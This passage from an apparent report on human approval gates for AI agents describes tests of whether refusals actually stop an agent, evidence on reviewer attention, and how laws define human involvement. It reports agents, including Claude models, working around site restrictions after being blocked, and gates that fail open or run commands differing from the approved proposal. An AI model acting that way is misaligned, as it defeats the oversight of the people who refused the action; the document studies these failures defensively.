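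Farrag and Saber studied what vendors publish, so their finding doesn't show how often classifiers give these approvals. A field naming the approver would fix this gap, but it wouldn't show whether a human approver had read anything.

### Four tests

The table lists four tests, what each estimates, and invented results for the company whose agent deletes old databases. The limits in the second and third rows are one-sided because every trial in those rows had the same result.

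| Test | What it estimates | Result | Estimate, with 95% interval or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse at random | Effect of refusal | Action happened after 196 of 200 approvals and 14 of 200 refusals | 0.91 (0.87 to 0.95) |
| Never answer | Probability of the action without an answer | 0 of 20 | 0 (at most 0.14) |
| Refuse while one component is missing | Probability of the action after a refusal, during that fault | 4 of 4 | 1 (at least 0.47) |
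| Plant wrong but harmless proposals | Sensitivity of sign-off | Reviewers refused 45 of 60 planted proposals and 12 of 600 safe ones | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.84) |

### Refusing at random

For the first test, the company copies its system into a contained environment, where a deletion harms nobody. The agent works as usual, but the company approves or refuses each request at random. The two groups of requests therefore otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of refusal as 0.98 − 0.07 = 0.91. The standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200), or about 0.021, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

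This calculation treats the 400 requests as independent. If they came from only 40 runs of the agent, a single run could account for many of the 14 failures, and the true uncertainty would be larger. It is safer to use one request per run, or to assign whole runs to approval or refusal.

The average should also be broken down by type of request. If 40 of the refused requests concerned backups and all 14 failures were among them, the agent ignored 35% of refusals about backups (interval 22% to 50%) and none of the other 160.

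Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If none of 200 refused actions had happened, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the agent ignores fewer than about 1.5% of refusals. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 refusals without a failure. Jarmak points out that a team may never collect enough observations to rule out a rare but serious failure, and concludes that even a clean local record cannot justify more autonomy for such an action.

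The test has to measure the outcome rather than the gate's response. Someone must check whether the database has been deleted by any route, after waiting long enough for a detour to finish. The contained copy must also include the possible detours. If it has no temporary disk, for example, the test can't show whether the agent would use one. An agent that recognises the test might also behave better than it does in normal use.

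A limited version of this test can run in production. The company randomly refuses some requests that a reviewer has approved, and never approves any that a reviewer refused. This causes some delay, and the result applies only to requests that reviewers approve, but those are the requests for which the log doesn't show what would have happened after a refusal.

### Evidence that a block does not always stop an agent

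In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on outside organisations' websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

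These cases are good evidence that a model may keep trying after one route is closed. They are weaker evidence about approval gates, because the obstacles in the published examples were errors, instructions and access limits, not a person refusing a request. We also can't calculate how often models keep trying without knowing how many times they met a restriction and stopped. One submission from July became known only in late September, which is a reason to keep monitoring for more than a day after a refusal.

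Anthropic also says that when the automatic check in its coding agent blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. A second attempt after a refusal is therefore normal and often useful. The test should count a failure only when the agent brings about what the reviewer refused.

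### Timeouts and broken parts

The second test is to leave a request unanswered for longer than any timer in the system. If the action runs, the gate is really a veto. Testing different ways of not answering is useful, since closing the page may not have the same effect as leaving it open.

A timer is ordinary software, which usually does the same thing each time under the same conditions, so twenty trials without a failure are stronger evidence than the 14% upper limit on the failure rate suggests. Reading the code and varying the conditions will reveal more than repeating one trial a thousand times. The number of trials matters for the agent because it is less predictable.

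Jarmak's gate audit applies this approach to the whole path from proposal to execution. The auditor removes or breaks each component the gate depends on, one at a time, and tries approvals, refusals, edits, cancellations, timeouts, expired approvals and any other route to the same action. A refused action must fail by every route. If an edit changes what a request authorises, the gate must require a new approval.

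Auditors should also test the approval gate in a contained environment, because a bad action that gets through in production causes a real incident.

Jarmak's own approval queue failed the audit. It was meant to reserve certain decisions for a person, but when components were missing, scripts could bypass the approval step. The system also didn't properly validate how it built commands, so the command that ran could differ from the proposal a person had reviewed. This second fault is easy to overlook because it can occur even when the reviewer reads the whole request.

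In another of Jarmak's systems, a check was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault. It stopped enforcing the rule when a required program was missing, which engineers call failing open. The two cases show that a gate can be installed and still not be in force, but they come from one author's systems and don't show how common the problem is.

In the invented example, all four refusals failed to stop the action while one component was missing. Four is a small sample, but one failure is enough to show that the gate can fail open. How much this matters depends on how often the component is missing. If it is missing 1% of the time, the average effect of refusal falls by only about 0.01. That average would be misleading if the agent itself had permission to remove the component.

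### What approval rates show

The first three tests concern the software and the agent. For evidence about reviewers, people often turn to approval rates.

Anthropic has published several approval rates for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic reported a later figure of 97% in August 2026. The two figures may cover different users and settings, so the rise needn't mean that people became less careful.

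An approval rate can't separate attention from good proposals. Let h be the share of proposals that are harmful, s the share of harmful ones that reviewers refuse, and f the share of safe ones they refuse. Then:

refusal rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

A refusal rate of 3% fits a perfect reviewer who receives 3% harmful proposals (h = 0.03, s = 1, f = 0). It also fits a reviewer who misses every harmful proposal and refuses about 3% of the safe ones (h = 0.01, s = 0, f ≈ 0.03). The refusal rate gives one equation with three unknowns, so more data of the same kind will not distinguish these cases.

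Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do not accept everything the agent proposes. However, users may reject a plan because of taste or priorities, which is different from spotting a dangerous command.

The rates, including the 97%, also leave out actions that never produced a prompt. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

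Users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, puts the share above 40% for people with 750 or more sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

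Many experienced users seem to give up the approval gate but still supervise by watching and stepping in, which amounts to a veto. Some of the change may just reflect users adjusting a default they never liked, and those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

### Planting bad proposals

To estimate s, someone has to know which proposals are bad. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, and intercepting any that a reviewer approves. The refusal rate for the inserted proposals is an estimate of s, and the refusal rate for ordinary proposals that later prove safe is an estimate of f. Subtracting f from s gives the sensitivity of sign-off.

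In the invented example, s is 0.75 and f is 0.02, so sensitivity is 0.73. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 60 planted proposals. If there were only ten and reviewers refused eight, the interval for s alone would run from 0.49 to 0.94.

The largest published test of this kind is Anthropic's. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%, with an interval of roughly 12% to 16%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

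The result counts against permission prompts, but it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The published figures don't include how often testers refused safe commands, so the figures give s but not sensitivity. Falling attention would explain the decline over a session, but so might the fact that people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

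In the same data, the classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused 6 of those, about 5%. Using these testers as a second check after the classifier would therefore have added very little protection.

Planted proposals must resemble the real danger, because reviewers who refuse an obvious command to wipe a disk may still approve a plausible request that names the wrong database. If the company plants too many, reviewers may become more alert than they would be in normal work. As a complementary test, Jarmak suggests asking reviewers, before they see the answer, which resources an action will affect and how they would undo it.

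Multiplying the two main results gives an estimate of the share of bad proposals the gate stops. In the invented example, a reviewer refuses a bad proposal with probability 0.75, and a refusal stops the agent with probability 0.93. If refusals of bad proposals stop the agent as often as random refusals do, the gate stops about 70% of bad proposals, with an interval from 59% to 80%. An auditor who tested only the software would have reported 93%.

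### Does reviewing make people worse at it?

A planted test measures how reviewers perform on one day, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents gradually damages the abilities it requires. Users must pursue their own goals while checking actions that arrive faster than they can assess them, so they fall back on quick rules of thumb. They also get less practice at the underlying work. When something goes wrong, they are poorly prepared to notice it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

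Some of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from coding agents, where experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Less direct evidence includes early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which AI developers train new models on the judgements of people whose oversight has already deteriorated.

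The argument combines two effects, fatigue and loss of skill, that call for different remedies. A break or a shorter queue might cure the approval fatigue that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, but it would not bring back lost skill. The planted-command test covers only changes within a session, and Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how much skill people lose by approving agents' actions over months or years. To measure that loss, a company could plant similar proposals every month and randomly assign some reviewers to spend part of their time doing the work themselves, which is close to the rotation that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

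### Signs to watch between tests

Between tests, a company can track the approval times, edits and rejections that Hsu and colleagues use to judge whether approval is real. They also suggest checking whether the approval screen shows which resource an action will affect.

Review time is useful mainly for identifying approvals given without reading. Someone who approves a long script in one second has not read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Edits are better evidence of control. Jarmak imagines a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its date range or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would have made a mistake every time without these corrections.

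Some evidence links such traces to results. Farrag and Saber cite a study of three software projects in which components had more defects after release if reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes, for example by approving them without discussion. This is a correlation, and it comes from people reviewing code before agents wrote much of it.

The same indicators can do harm if a company mistakes unread approvals for evidence that the agent is reliable. Jarmak discusses a practitioner's suggestion to consider giving an agent more autonomy over a type of action once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. No measurements support this threshold. An administrator who approves everything unread would score 100%. The company would then remove the gate because nobody had been using it, and wrongly conclude that the agent could be trusted.

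## Do people and legal rules count a nominal approval as human control?

A company that tests its approval gate and finds that nobody reads the requests might still hope that the sign-offs will shift blame to its staff or satisfy a regulator. Whether they do depends on how people decide what caused an outcome and on what counts as human involvement under each law.

### Who caused it, the person or the AI?

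*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with online participants in the UK and the US. Each participant read a story in which an exchange between a user and an AI system led to the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, a graded version of the but-for test.

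In the first study, the user asked the AI only to make money quickly, and the AI decided to hack the bank. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. In the second study, some participants read that the user had explicitly told the AI to break into the accounts. They rated the user as more of a cause (82) than the AI (62), even though they thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24) and without the AI (22).

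The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a man called Henry Brown did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado compared the answers of 160 new participants with those from the second study:

| Instruction and role | Causal rating if human | Causal rating if AI | Likelihood of losses without the human | Likelihood of losses without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, gives it | 82 | 56 | 24 | 31 |
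| Explicit, carries it out | 84 | 62 | 29 | 22 |
| Vague, gives it | 51 | 27 | 41 | 46 |
| Vague, carries it out | 93 | 80 | 23 | 19 |

In every role, participants rated a human as more of a cause than an AI, by 13 to 26 points. Their counterfactual ratings for a human and an AI in the same role differed by only 3 to 8 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The samples may have been too small to detect a small difference, but swapping the human and the AI clearly affected the causal ratings more.

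The ratings also depended on who had chosen the crime. Participants rated the human higher in either role when the instruction was explicit, but rated whoever did the hacking higher when it was vague. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following explicit orders as a mechanism that passes on the user's decision, but see a human given the same orders as able to decline. This explanation is a conjecture, because they didn't measure perceived control.

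The ratings also changed with the amount of detail in the story. The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. The causal rating of a user who gave the vague instruction fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. In the fourth study, it fell to 38 when the story mentioned a developer who had skipped safety tests. That story also had the user leave the AI unsupervised to go shopping, which one might have expected to raise the rating. Adding characters to a story seems to affect people's judgements much as adding variables to a formal model can change whether an approval counts as a cause.

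These users start the chain of events, whereas an approver acts after the agent has chosen what to do. An administrator who reads a harmful proposal and approves it resembles the user who gave explicit orders, since both accept the harmful means. One who approves it unread is more like the user who gave a vague order and never chose the hack. If people judge by this resemblance, they will see the unread approval as less of a cause, even though either approval would be equally necessary for the action. The studies didn't test this prediction, and none of the stories included a backup.

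### When there is only one option to approve

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge their own part in an accident. Their 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. In each emergency, a simulated AI system left all six listed actions available, or only four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. With one action, the task was much like an approval gate, except that rejecting the action did nothing to save the drone.

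In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants who had only ever been given one option felt less responsible for the crash than those given two, four or six. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt less able to foresee or understand it. Responsibility ratings did not differ significantly among the other three groups, so a choice between two actions was apparently enough to make participants feel more responsible.

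Nothing participants chose could have saved the drone in the last emergency, however many options they had, so the groups' ratings can't reflect a difference in what participants could have achieved at that point. Participants seem to have judged by whether they had a choice. However, the causality scale doesn't separate causing from preventing. One of its three statements was "I caused the drone to crash", and the other two were about whether the participant could have avoided or prevented the crash.

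Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers might offer pseudo-choices instead. The last emergency suggests that pseudo-choices would keep people feeling responsible, because people with several useless options felt more responsible than people with one.

In the first nine emergencies, participants with one option made the best decisions, because the AI system always left the correct action available and they only had to accept it. Accuracy improved in this study only when participants had almost nothing left to contribute. Across all four groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

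### What such judgements are evidence of

Theories of actual causation rely partly on ordinary judgements, such as the majority view that flipping a railway switch did not cause the train to arrive. Experiments can test whether people make these judgements. But when Carro and Lagnado asked participants in the first study to explain their answers, 26% of the responses referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to broken norms. Some participants may therefore have been judging blame when they rated causes.

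The ratings also help predict how a jury or the public might react to an accident. Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, which is one reason Carro and Lagnado give for studying it. People could therefore hold a company's administrator responsible for a deletion the administrator had no power to prevent.

These judgements can't settle whether a gate gives someone control, because what happens when that person refuses depends on the agent and its software, not on what participants believe. Surveys can show what people mean by "control", but a company that wants to protect its data might need something different.

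### Actual influence on the result

Many of the legal rules cover only important decisions about people, so deleting an old database is a poor test of them. A better test is a bank's agent that estimates customers' creditworthiness and proposes to cut one customer's credit limit to zero. An employee must approve the cut. In the backup version, the employee reads the file carefully and agrees, but an overnight program would have made the cut anyway. In the rubber-stamp version, no such program exists, but the employee approves every cut without reading the file.

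The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. Under European guidance on this right, a company cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

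The unread approval fails this test, although the bank could not have cut the limit without it. The guidance requires both power, here the authority to change the decision, and influence, here the effect of the person's judgement on the result.

The backup version is less clear. The careful employee had influence over "the result" if that means what the agent does at noon, but not if it means whether the customer still has credit the next day. The purpose of the rule favours the second reading, because the rule protects the customer. But on that reading, a considered human decision would count as automated because of a program that never ran. The bank might reply that an overnight cut would have been a separate automated decision that needed its own legal exception. That is a reasonable way to classify the two decisions, but it gives the employee no more power to help the customer.

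### When the score is already the decision

The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, had to decide whether a later human decision can exempt a machine's output from the same rule. The German company SCHUFA calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

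The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether the applicant gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. It had also pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't have the information.

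The test is how strongly the lender's action "draws" on the score. The CJEU used it to assess the score's effect on the applicant, not how much thought the lender's staff gave to each case. It found the processing automated because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The ruling does not ban scoring outright. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

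By analogy, if employees approve whatever the agent proposes, its proposal to cut the credit limit could count as the decision. The employee's approval would then come too late to make the decision a human one. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA was a separate company from the bank, while the agent belongs to the bank.

The finding about "almost all cases" has the same weakness as a high approval rate, because careful employees may also agree with nearly everything an accurate agent proposes. The court didn't have to address this problem, since the question put to it already described the lender as drawing strongly on the score.

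This approach works well when the backup, the overnight program, uses the same score as the agent. A low score then leads to the cut whether or not the employee approves, so the score plays a determining role even if the employee studies the file for an hour. We don't need to decide whether the employee's approval was a cause, because the test is how much the machine's output determined the outcome.

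### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of the GDPR rule, a change that took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or don't qualify.

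The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, has proposed a more detailed test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists what the person involved should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
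- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data

The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May.

A person can have "actual impact" on a decision while agreeing with the machine. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the manager did what the flag suggested. This seems to be because the manager could have decided differently after looking at the data. For that to be true, the manager must be able to refuse in practice, and the manager's judgement must depend on the case.

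The person must do this for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since a designer can't alter a particular outcome later. Some philosophical accounts of meaningful human control do give weight to what designers understand and accept responsibility for.

An unread approval therefore fails the draft test. The careful approval may also fail when the overnight program is in place, because the employee has authority over the agent's proposal but can't influence whether the customer keeps the credit.

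Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK law generally allows significant automated decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. The bank must tell customers about these decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. If the bank calls its unread approvals human decisions, customers may lose these safeguards without getting a real human decision.

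The same section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves everything unread has such an opportunity, so the decision is not entirely automated, although the same unread approval would fail the test for a bank. Read literally, the word "or" means that even an officer who could only accept would be enough, so the test requires little more than a human's presence.

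### The power to override and stop

The EU's AI Act takes another approach in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
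- intervene or stop the system, for example with a button that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These are mostly powers, plus the understanding needed to use them. The safe-state requirement resembles Carey and Everitt's caution condition, since a power to stop is of little use if stopping leaves things worse.

In the backup version, the employee can override the agent, so Article 14 may be satisfied if the overnight program is a separate system. If the program is part of the same AI system, the override does not work. Vendors would therefore have a reason to define the system narrowly. In the rubber-stamp version, the employee may have all the required abilities but use none of them. Article 14's reference to automation bias shows that the legislators foresaw this problem, but enabling people to remain aware of a bias doesn't ensure that they resist it.

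*Article 14* sets a stricter requirement for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Either person can therefore block the action, which neither could do alone if one approval were enough. On paper, the requirement to verify also rules out approving a match without checking it.

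None of this applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main group of high-risk obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This group includes AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit agent in 2026 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

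### Human judgement over weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets United States policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, and the word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgement is enough.

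A weapon that attacked after its operator refused would presumably fail this standard, because the operator's judgement would make no difference. But a weapon could still pass if its operator approved every target without reviewing it, because the design would leave room for judgement that the operator did not use. The directive separately requires operators to take appropriate care, so the fault would lie with the operator or the command rather than the design.

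An officer who approves every target without reviewing it would satisfy a bare pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, and so would an officer whose refusals the weapon ignores. A pledge of "human control" sounds stronger, but it rules out these cases only if the parties agree on what control means.

### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the two versions. The answers are inferences from the rules' wording, and a court or regulator might disagree, especially about backups.

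| Rule | Main criterion | Careful approval with a backup | Unread approval without a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidance on automated decisions | Influence, plus authority | Depends on what "the result" means | Not human involvement |
| SCHUFA ruling | Influence of the machine's output | Automated, if the backup uses the same score | Probably automated |
| UK general rule, with the ICO's draft | Influence, plus authority and competence | Doubtful | Not meaningful involvement |
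| UK rule for the intelligence services | Opportunity, close to presence | Enough | Enough |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Power, plus understanding | Enough if the backup is a separate system | May be enough |
| US weapons directive | Power to exercise judgement | Not enough if the weapon attacks anyway | Design may be enough |

The rules on automated decisions and the AI Act can both apply to the same credit agent, and complying with one doesn't guarantee complying with the other. Suppose the bank gives its employee training, a clear screen, a working override and a stop button, but the employee approves 300 cuts a day without opening a file. From December 2027, the bank could cite those features as evidence that the agent's design complies with Article 14. Under the European guidance, each of the 300 cuts would still count as a fully automated decision.
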